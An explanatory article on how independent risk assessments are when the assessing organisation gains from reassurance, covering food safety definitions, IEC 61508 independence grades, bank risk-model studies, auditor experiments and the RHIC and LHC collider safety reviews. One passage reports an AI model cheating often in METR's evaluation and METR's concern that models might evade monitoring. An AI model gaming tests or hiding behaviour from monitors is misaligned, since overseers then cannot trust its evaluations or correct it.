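# Independence of risk assessments made inside organisations that gain from a reassuring result

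## What independence means for a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers write them for chemical plants, food scientists for additives, physicists for new machines and AI companies for new models. The assessors often work for the organisation that wants to build, sell or run the thing they are assessing. That organisation gains if they find the risk acceptable, so everyone else has to decide how far to believe the result. An assessment is independent to the extent that the assessors can choose their methods, reach a conclusion and report it without pressure from anyone who gains from a particular answer.

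### Estimate, decision and announcement

Suppose the freezer in a school kitchen fails overnight and the cook finds the chicken half-thawed in the morning. Working out how likely the chicken is to make children ill, and how ill, is risk assessment. Deciding whether to serve it is risk management. Telling parents about it afterwards is risk communication. In a small kitchen, one cook may do all three.

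The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, officially defines the three activities. FAO's *Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius* divides risk assessment into four steps: identify the hazard (here, bacteria), describe what it does to people and at what dose, estimate how much of it people will eat, and combine these into an estimate that includes its uncertainties. It defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which somebody weighs the options with the assessment as one input among several. In Food Safety News' *World Health Organization holds first meeting for food safety community* (2022), Moez Sanaa of the World Health Organization said that the assessors supply the science and the risk manager, who is responsible for the controls, decides what to do.

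Other fields use these terms differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the general standard ISO 31000 and uses "risk management" for the whole sequence from planning to mitigation, including the risk estimate. The Codex usage is more helpful for questions of independence because it distinguishes the estimate from the decision, and a wish about the decision can bias the estimate. The Codex principles that FAO publishes call for a "functional separation" of the two, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. They also describe interaction between assessors and managers as essential in practice, since assessors who never talk to managers may answer a question that no manager has.

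Now suppose a catering firm runs the kitchen and pays for new chicken if the old chicken is thrown out. The firm is then an interested organisation. Calling it interested doesn't imply dishonesty, and the cook may sincerely think the chicken is fine. The gain can be a sale, a budget, a launch date, or not having to admit an earlier mistake. An organisation can also gain from an alarming result, as when a consultant sells the remedy. How much an interest changes an estimate has to be measured, as researchers have done among banks and auditors.

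### From the question to the published report

Pressure can enter a risk assessment long before anyone estimates a risk, when someone writes the terms of reference, which set the question, scope and deadline. For example, "did the freezer stay within the legal limit until midnight?" may have a reassuring answer even when "is this chicken safe to eat?" does not. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this planning stage determines which impacts get attention, whom the assessors consult and how much risk counts as acceptable. An organisation that controls the question can therefore get a reassuring report from honest assessors.

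An organisation can also influence the result through its choice of assessors. A manager who knows the experts' opinions in advance can choose those likely to give a reassuring answer, without needing to pressure them later. The organisation usually controls most of the evidence too, such as temperature logs, test results and access to the staff who were on shift. It can provide this late, or provide only what the assessors thought to request.

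Assessors have to use judgment, because the data rarely leave them only one reasonable answer. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how widely the answers can differ. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. An assessor with a stake in the result could have picked one and defended it.

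The assessor's superiors become involved at sign-off. Under IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, an assessment ends in a recommendation of acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Qualified acceptance is an obvious compromise, since a rejection can become an acceptance with conditions that someone must meet later. The pressure at this stage comes through the reporting line, from whoever receives the findings and decides the assessor's pay, promotion and dismissal.

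Most people read only the summary, and a press officer who took no part in the work may write it. "Probably safe, but we could not test the portions at the back" can be shortened to "tests found no problem". Finally, an organisation that controls publication can release a report after the decision has been made, redact it (remove material as confidential), or publish only the reassuring reports.

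### Independent of what?

Independence can refer to several separate protections because the pressures on assessors differ. An assessor may belong to a different organisation from the one being assessed, be paid from another source, or have a career that the organisation can't affect. The assessor may also have a right to see the evidence without relying on the organisation's goodwill. Finally, the assessor may have editorial control, which is the power to decide what the report contains and when it is published.

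The national audit offices that check government spending endorsed eight principles of independence in 2007, now INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019). One principle covers secure tenure and legal immunity for the head of the office. Separate principles cover unrestricted access to information, freedom over the content and timing of reports, and money and staff. According to the preamble, no audit office meets all the detailed provisions. The principles also depend on each other. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) gives the example of an office with a broad mandate and too little money to carry it out.

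Assessors often have some of these protections and lack others. A consultant works for a different firm but still hopes for the client's next contract. A scientist with a permanent post in a government laboratory has job security and full access to the files, but may need a minister's permission to publish. METR, a separate organisation, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning and a version with the guardrails off, both provided by OpenAI. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not treat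 the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An assessment's independence can depend as much on who controls the equipment as on who controls the text. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also coded twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that authority over design alone never yielded more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the coding relies on published documents, which may leave out informal arrangements.

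They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. On this view, a payment threatens independence mainly when the payer can stop it after seeing where the work is heading. They also require that evaluators be able to repeat their tests and keep assessing over time, so being free to publish once is not enough if the evaluator then loses access.

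A remedy has to match the specific threat to independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes disclosing evaluators' financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, among other measures. Disclosure does not stop a developer from controlling the evaluators' notes and records, which the paper treats as a separate danger.

### Graded independence in IEC 61508

Industrial safety engineers treat independence as a matter of degree that depends on the stakes. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that act when something dangerous happens, such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure climbs. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, dates the standard's first publication to 1998 and treats the 2010 edition as current. The standard has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and higher levels require more reliable safety systems.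 It also requires a functional safety assessment, a review of whether the system achieves the safety it should, before the hazard is present.

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines three grades of independent assessor for the mining industry. An independent person takes no part in the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for that phase. An independent organisation, the highest grade, is a "third party", meaning a division, subsidiary or outside body with its own management and resources.

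The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) set out the minimum grades of independence in two tables with the same pattern. In one, the grade depends on the consequence of a failure. This table applies to most of the system's life, including early hazard analysis. In the other, the grade depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), and the table applies to the design and construction of the safety system.

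| Assessor | Consequence A, or SIL 1 | Consequence B, or SIL 2 | Consequence C, or SIL 3 | Consequence D, or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Sufficient | Sufficient in familiar cases | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum in novel or complex cases | Sufficient in familiar cases | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum in novel or complex cases | Minimum |

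Consequence A is typically a minor injury, B a serious permanent injury or one death, C several deaths and D very many. For B and C, a new technology, a complicated or unstandardised design, or a team with no experience of anything similar raises the requirement to the higher grade of independence. *Functional Safety Assessments*, from Yokogawa, summarises the 2010 table and shows the same pattern by SIL. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains the increase in required independence as protection against "self-confirmation bias", the tendency of people to find their own work sound. Both companies sell such assessments and so have an interest in strict requirements, but IEC's text supports what they say about the grades.

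The scheme is less strict than the table looks. In the 1997 text the grades are recommendations, and a project can go below them if it writes down its reasons. An "independent organisation" may also be part of the same company. IEC's note on this point, which the automation firm Omron still quoted in 2025, allows a company to use its own people if they are skilled in risk assessment and separate in management and resources from those responsible for the main development. A small firm without such a body may need outsiders even for the lower grades. The tables grade only organisational distance and don't cover who edits the report or who hires the assessor next time.

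The required grade of independence depends on how bad a failure would be, or on the safety integrity level (SIL), and somebody has to estimate either one first. If the interested organisation estimates low, it gets both a less demanding target and a less independent checker. Sammarco and Fries recommend an early independent review of the declared SIL, which would catch a low estimate, but they leave that review to the manufacturer's discretion.

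### What a reassuring report is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what readers gain from independence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. An independent assessor reassures readers about 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones. An assessor who benefits from a reassuring result does so for 99% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones.

| | Independent assessor | Interested assessor |
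|---|---|---|
| Safe systems with a reassuring report | 855 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Unsafe systems with a reassuring report | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All reassuring reports | 865 | 961 |
| Chance of danger after reassurance | 10/865, about 1.2% | 70/961, about 7.3% |

The reader starts by putting the chance of danger at 10%. The independent assessor's reassurance cuts it to 1.2%. The interested assessor's reassurance cuts it by only a little more than a quarter, even though more than nine in ten of that assessor's reassuring reports are true. A good record of true reassurances is therefore weak evidence of independence when most systems are safe. The result depends mainly on the share of unsafe systems that the assessor passes. If the independent assessor reassured in 99% of safe cases instead of 95%, the chance of danger after reassurance would fall only from 1.2% to 1.1%.

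A warning, unlike a reassurance, deserves slightly more belief when it comes from an interested assessor. The interested assessor flags 39 systems, of which 30 are unsafe (77%), while the independent one flags 135, of which 90 are unsafe (67%). But the interested assessor flags far fewer systems overall and misses 70 unsafe ones.

Readers often cannot tell which sort of assessor wrote a report. If they think the two sorts equally likely, they should still see a 4.4% chance of danger after reading a reassuring report. Honest work therefore loses much of its value when nobody can check the assessor's independence, so an organisation with nothing to hide has a reason to want visible safeguards.

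### The case for assessing from inside

Outsiders are not always the better assessors. The people who built a system know where it is fragile and which tests they skipped, and they are there when it changes. Third-party assessments of AI vary widely in access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and companies often update their systems without giving third parties the access they need to reassess them. METR, itself an outsider, worried that future models might look well behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and wrote that ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems.

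The other argument for assessing risk internally is responsibility. Yokogawa notes that the operator of a plant may delegate safety work but keeps the final responsibility for it. The operator therefore needs to understand the risk at first hand, and making the assessment is a good way to do so. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, describes a similar division of labour, in which internal teams assess what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and third parties "complement and support" them. The Forum represents companies with an interest in the matter, so its preference for this arrangement carries little weight on its own. The argument from access is stronger because METR makes it too.

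Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence. She criticised the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her objection applies to insiders setting and marking the tests, but much less to insiders supplying evidence, without which an outsider may do little good. Add to the invented example an assessor with no stake in the result but poor access, who reassures in 95% of the safe cases and also in 60% of the unsafe ones, because the faults are in files the organisation never handed over. The chance of danger after that reassurance is about 6.6%, only slightly lower than the 7.3% after reassurance from the interested assessor. To guard against this, IEC's text gives assessors of every grade of independence access to everyone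 involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment.

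## How an interest in the result changes the estimate

A bank that lends to a furniture maker has to estimate how likely the firm is to default on the loan. International rules let large banks hold less of their shareholders' money against a loan when that estimate is low, which leaves more money for other lending. The bank therefore gains from a low estimate, and this gain can affect the estimate in several ways.

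Motivated reasoning is one way an interest in the result changes the estimate. An analyst who would like the firm to be sound may accept a good sales figure at once and send a bad one back for checking. She believes the resulting estimate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

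The bank can also choose among models and data. Suppose five reasonable models estimate the chance of default at 1.4%, 1.7%, 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.6%, and the true figure is 2.0%. The models are right on average, but a bank that adopts the lowest estimate understates the risk by 30% without altering any model's output. Staff selection has a similar but slower effect. If the bank promotes analysts whose estimates let loans go ahead, it will eventually employ mostly optimists who sincerely believe their estimates.

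Finally, the bank may underreport strategically: it believes the figure is 2.0% and reports 1.4%.

Strategic and unconscious bias can produce the same low figure, but they need different remedies. A fine may deter a bank that knowingly reports the wrong number, but it does little about analysts who think their number is right. One way to tell the two biases apart is to ask assessors for a private estimate and pay them only for accuracy. If the private estimate is accurate and the public one is not, they shaded the public one on purpose. If both are wrong in the same direction, they probably believe what they reported.

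### Judgements made for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in the laboratory after a first experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as how much of a lifetime membership fee a shop should count as this year's income. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the auditors worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's made no detectable difference.

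This pressure was weak, since the client was imaginary and nobody had to justify a decision. The auditors also had reasons to be wary of bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In the second experiment, the researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company that was up for sale. The agents wrote a report for their clients, and then a valuation that only the experimenter saw. The researchers asked them to make this valuation as impartial as they could. Agents earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. A third experiment, with another 112 people, used almost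 the same procedure.

| Agents' average private valuation | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million |

The bias therefore persisted when the agents gave their private view and stood to earn money for accuracy. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. In the second experiment, the shifts they reported added up to a gap of about $1 million between the two sides. In the third, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

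How the agents were paid mattered less than the researchers expected. Some had a fixed fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some hoped for future business from the client. Private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and agents on a fixed fee also favoured their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client influenced private beliefs more than money did. But the experiment had only 56 agents across the three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The third experiment kept pay fixed and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

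The private valuations may not exactly reflect what the agents believed. The agents had just defended a figure in writing, and some may have repeated it to look consistent. The reward was also only three dollars, and nobody risked prosecution for fraud. Moore and colleagues doubt that legal penalties would remove the bias, because a penalty is distant and uncertain while the client is close at hand, but they did not test this.

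### Different banks, the same loan

Banks have money at stake in their own risk estimates, and researchers can check many of these estimates. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, allow a large bank to use its own models to calculate its required capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). The main input is the estimated probability that a borrower will default within a year. For a typical corporate loan, lowering this estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the loan's risk-weighted size from 90% to 75% of its face value, and the required capital falls in proportion, by about a sixth.

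In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) looked at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to the same borrower and so should estimate roughly the same probability of default. The data covered 15 banks and more than 7,500 borrowers in the United States between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they compared each bank's estimate with the median. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

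Banks with less capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same loans. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan by a third.

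The link between low capital and low risk estimates also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. A lasting taste for risk, which might lead a bank to hold little capital and sincerely think its borrowers are safe, cannot explain that. Slow selection of optimistic staff is unlikely to explain it for the same reason. The link also remained after they allowed for how choosy each bank was, which addresses another innocent explanation, that a bank short of capital might join only those loans it considers safer than other banks do. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information and so more room for judgement.

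This design measures disagreement between banks, not accuracy. On at least half of the loans, only two banks reported an estimate, so the "median" was the midpoint between them and could not show which bank was right. All 15 banks gained from low estimates, and the comparison would miss any bias they shared. The published article, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), has the same main findings.

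### Estimates against actual defaults

Comparing estimates with actual defaults can reveal a bias even when all the banks share it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German loan records from 2008 to 2012, when 45 large banks were moving to the new rules one portfolio at a time. Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio before it moved. During the transition, each bank estimated default probabilities for all its corporate loans, but the estimates affected required capital only in the portfolios that had already moved.

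Many firms borrowed from two banks, one whose risk estimates determined the capital it had to hold and one whose estimates did not. For the same firm in the same year, the first bank's estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the second's. This reduced the capital the first bank needed by 12.5% to 17.5%.

| Loans from the same 45 banks | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not |
|---|---|---|
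| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimated default rates were too low in every year, through a downturn and a recovery, for loans whose required capital depended on those estimates. For other loans, the estimates were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on the first group by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

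Supervisors approved the better-performing models first, so the two groups of loans differed, and the estimates for the first group should have been more accurate. Those models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but their estimates were too low overall.

Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk most where they had most to gain, such as when they were short of capital. The two loan studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Required capital rises steeply with the probability of default for safe borrowers and more gently for risky ones. Behn and colleagues predicted and found the most understatement for safe borrowers, reasoning that a small reduction there saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos predicted the most for risky borrowers, because saving the same amount takes a larger reduction, and their results also matched their prediction.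 The difference may come from the units, since Behn and colleagues' German study measured proportional changes and Plosser and Santos's American study measured changes in percentage points. But if the motive of saving capital can explain both results, neither is strong evidence that banks act on it.

### Trading losses

A bank's estimate of its trading risk can be checked within days. Banks report a "value at risk", usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with a sound model should exceed that loss about 0.63 times per quarter. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger value at risk rather than have more of these breaches, so the number of breaches tests the estimate itself.

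Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, slightly fewer than accurate risk estimates would produce. But the average was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity (shareholders' money as a share of its assets) fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues calculate, on simplifying assumptions, that such a bank was understating its trading risk by about 20%. The effect of lower equity on breaches was several times larger in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

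The comparison accounts for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks, but it accounts less well for a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis and so lost equity while its model was failing. Begley and colleagues addressed this by using the penalty for breaches. Regulators multiply a bank's value at risk by 3 to set its capital requirement. Once the bank has had five or more breaches in a year, they raise the multiplier towards 4 and examine its model more closely. A bank with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters can expect this treatment anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. Such banks averaged 2.4 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.3 for banks with three or fewer.

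Begley and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to get suddenly worse at exactly that point. This is reasonable when comparing banks with three and four breaches, but the test covers a much wider range. It also has only 24 observations above the line, and most of the breaches in the sample came during the financial crisis, when one bad quarter could easily follow another. The link between falling equity and later breaches is better evidence than the penalty test.

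### Did the banks believe their own figures?

The interest rate on a loan roughly indicates the bank's private estimate of the risk, because a bank that charges too little for risk loses its own money. The German banks charged more for loans they gave lower probabilities of default. Plosser and Santos had enough data to study loan pricing at eight of the banks in their sample, and the reported probabilities explained less of the variation in prices at those with less capital. Some staff at these banks apparently knew things about the borrowers that the reported figures left out.

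This need not mean that anyone lied. The people who set a loan's price may not be the people who build the risk models, and the modellers may have trusted their results. When the German banks moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimated probability of default did not fall significantly, although it would have if staff had simply lowered the numbers. The problem was concentrated in new lending, where by 2010 the estimates understated the risk of default by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud and compare them to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

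Studies of banks give more direct evidence about the choice of model. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate value at risk, including the simulation method, how long a bank assumes it will hold an asset and how much past data it uses. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues similarly found that when a bank had less equity, its reported risk responded less to recent swings in the market. The data do not show whether banks made these choices cynically or in good faith.

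Strategic bias depends on the penalties for it. A bank short of capital may risk a penalty next year in return for relief today, so a delayed penalty deters least when the bank is in trouble. Unconscious bias responds even less to penalties. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, which would limit both kinds of bias. Moore and colleagues go further and suggest that ending the assessor's allegiance to the client may be the only way to remove the conflict.

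### Risks with no outcomes to check

These researchers could all check an estimate against an expert valuation, another bank's estimate of the same borrower, or what happened later. With 50,000 loans, a default probability of 1.8% implies 900 defaults in a year, and 2.5% implies 1,250. One year of data is usually enough to reveal the difference.

Most assessments of rare disasters have no such check. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant puts the chance of a major explosion at 1 in 10,000 per year, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of 30 years without an explosion is 99.7% under the owner's figure and 97% under the true one. Even after 30 years without an explosion, the neighbours would have almost no evidence about which figure is right.

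The shared-loan method could still help, because it doesn't require a known outcome. Several assessors with different stakes could separately estimate the chance of an explosion, and readers could see whether those with more to gain gave lower figures. But Plosser and Santos had about 150,000 estimates, and a new technology may have only one or two assessments. If everyone qualified to assess it works in the same industry, their estimates may agree because they share an interest.

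The bank studies give reason to expect that, where judgement is needed, estimates will tend to move towards what the assessor's organisation wants, especially when it is under strain. Behn and colleagues cite work by Berg and Koziol as confirming their findings in another setting, but all of this research concerns banks, and much of it covers the years around one financial crisis, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. Supervisors approved the German banks' models, the banks had to validate them every year, and the estimates could soon be compared with actual defaults. The plant's assessors face weaker checks and have a wider range of defensible answers, which leaves room for a larger bias. However, they may work next to the tank that could explode, so, unlike loan analysts, they could be hurt if they underestimate the risk.

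Readers therefore can't use the banks' percentages as a correction factor. If they assumed that the plant's owner had understated the risk by 29%, as banks did at the upper end of the German range, they would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,100, still far below the example's true figure of 1 in 1,000.

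## Who sets the question and picks the panel: the safety of particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth, a risk with even fewer outcomes to check than an explosion at a chemical plant. Brookhaven asked physicists to report on whether this could happen, and others at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also wrote about it. Most of these physicists had ties to the machines.

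### The Brookhaven panel

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might make "strangelets", which he compared to a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but journalists took up the story. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists for a report: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale.

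The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, quotes Marburger's instructions to the panel. He asked it "to reduce to a single comprehensive report the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. In the quoted passage, he asks for a compilation of arguments but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or tell anyone to look for flaws.

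The law professor Eric Johnson describes the panel's ties in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016). The judge Richard Posner had noted that all four members either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for their own theories. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for Brookhaven, also funded research by all four. In August 1999, Jaffe told an MIT newspaper that the director had to take even an "absurd" safety question seriously, because ignoring it could damage the laboratory's reputation. The panel finished in September and saw no reason to delay RHIC, which started in 2000.

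Jaffe may have thought the question absurd because he understood the physics. But Marburger had chosen at least one panel member, Wilczek, who had already published a reassuring opinion, and readers had no report from a panel with other interests to compare with this one.

### Strangelets and the Moon

The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think matter with many "strange" quarks, a heavier kind, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of such matter, and nobody has observed one. A strangelet with a positive charge would attract electrons and behave like an odd atom. One with a negative charge would attract nuclei and might absorb them, growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

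Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to have an effect, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and the lump must have a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone was enough to exclude the danger.

They also looked for evidence in nature. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains plenty of iron for them to hit. If such collisions could easily make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would no longer exist.

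Three physicists in CERN's theory division found a gap in this argument. CERN also had a stake in the answer, because it was planning a similar experiment, ALICE. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon might fly on at great speed and break up, whereas RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. So they considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later make the stars explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, which limits the chance of disaster to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

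Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in that argument. A strangelet might last a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start growing on Earth, and still decay before it reached a star. They thought this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that no purely empirical limit was totally satisfactory.

### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, examined whether the limits from nature were reassuring on their own, as both teams had first suggested. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive. The limit from exploding stars gives 0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths. The table applies the same calculation to the limits in the revised Brookhaven report.

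| Natural collisions used as a stand-in for RHIC's | Limit on the chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei hitting iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Iron hitting iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei hitting iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |
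| Gold-like nuclei meeting in space, at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because they thought strangelets were more likely at lower energies and iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. The Moon limit based on the collisions most like RHIC's provides no assurance of safety.

These figures are upper limits. Kent says that the true risk may be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right. But anyone who relies only on an upper limit should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Kent thought it clear that RHIC would not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent multiplied them because risk analysts normally treat a large loss of life as at least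 as bad, per death, as a small one. On that view, a risk at the upper limit is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

A defender of RHIC could reply that the experiment also had benefits. Kent partly accepts this, but a laboratory that makes this argument has to argue that the benefits justify the risk, and can no longer call the risk negligible.

Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had developed Brookhaven's criteria for acceptable risk without risk professionals or representatives of the wider public. The published assessments made no comparison with safety standards for other hazards. Kent made one using a British rule for nuclear waste, which allows a yearly risk of about one in a million for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the whole population, the rule implies a limit of about 1 in 1,000 trillion per year, two million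 times lower than the upper bound on the yearly risk derived from exploding stars.

In February 2000, months after the first reports, a Brookhaven memo discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent rejected the test because one danger does not justify adding another. The timing is also a problem, because people who choose a threshold after seeing the estimate can choose one that the estimate meets.

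### Misread safety margins

Both teams also misinterpreted their limits. Dar and colleagues had a limit of 1 in 500 million per year and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At that limit, running the machine that long would carry about a 63% chance of disaster.

The first Brookhaven report said that the upper limit on the risk, based on evidence from exploding stars, was 100 million times lower than safety required. By that standard, a risk equal to two expected disasters in ten years would have been acceptable. The report also said that upper limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

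In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how this had happened. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could hardly have survived. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that disaster was not almost certain, but almost no evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance.

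After Kent, an outsider, raised these problems, the panel removed its reassuring descriptions, refined its calculation, which lowered the ceilings tenfold, and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original report.

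### CERN reviews its own machine

CERN's management commissioned two safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which can reach much higher energies than RHIC. The first, by a group that CERN described as independent experts, appeared in 2003, during construction. The second appeared in June 2008, a few months before the collider started.

The second report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), lists four of its five authors at CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) counts all five as members of the division. The report mainly bases its treatment of black holes on a paper that one of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with Steven Giddings. Giddings was due to take up a visiting position at CERN.

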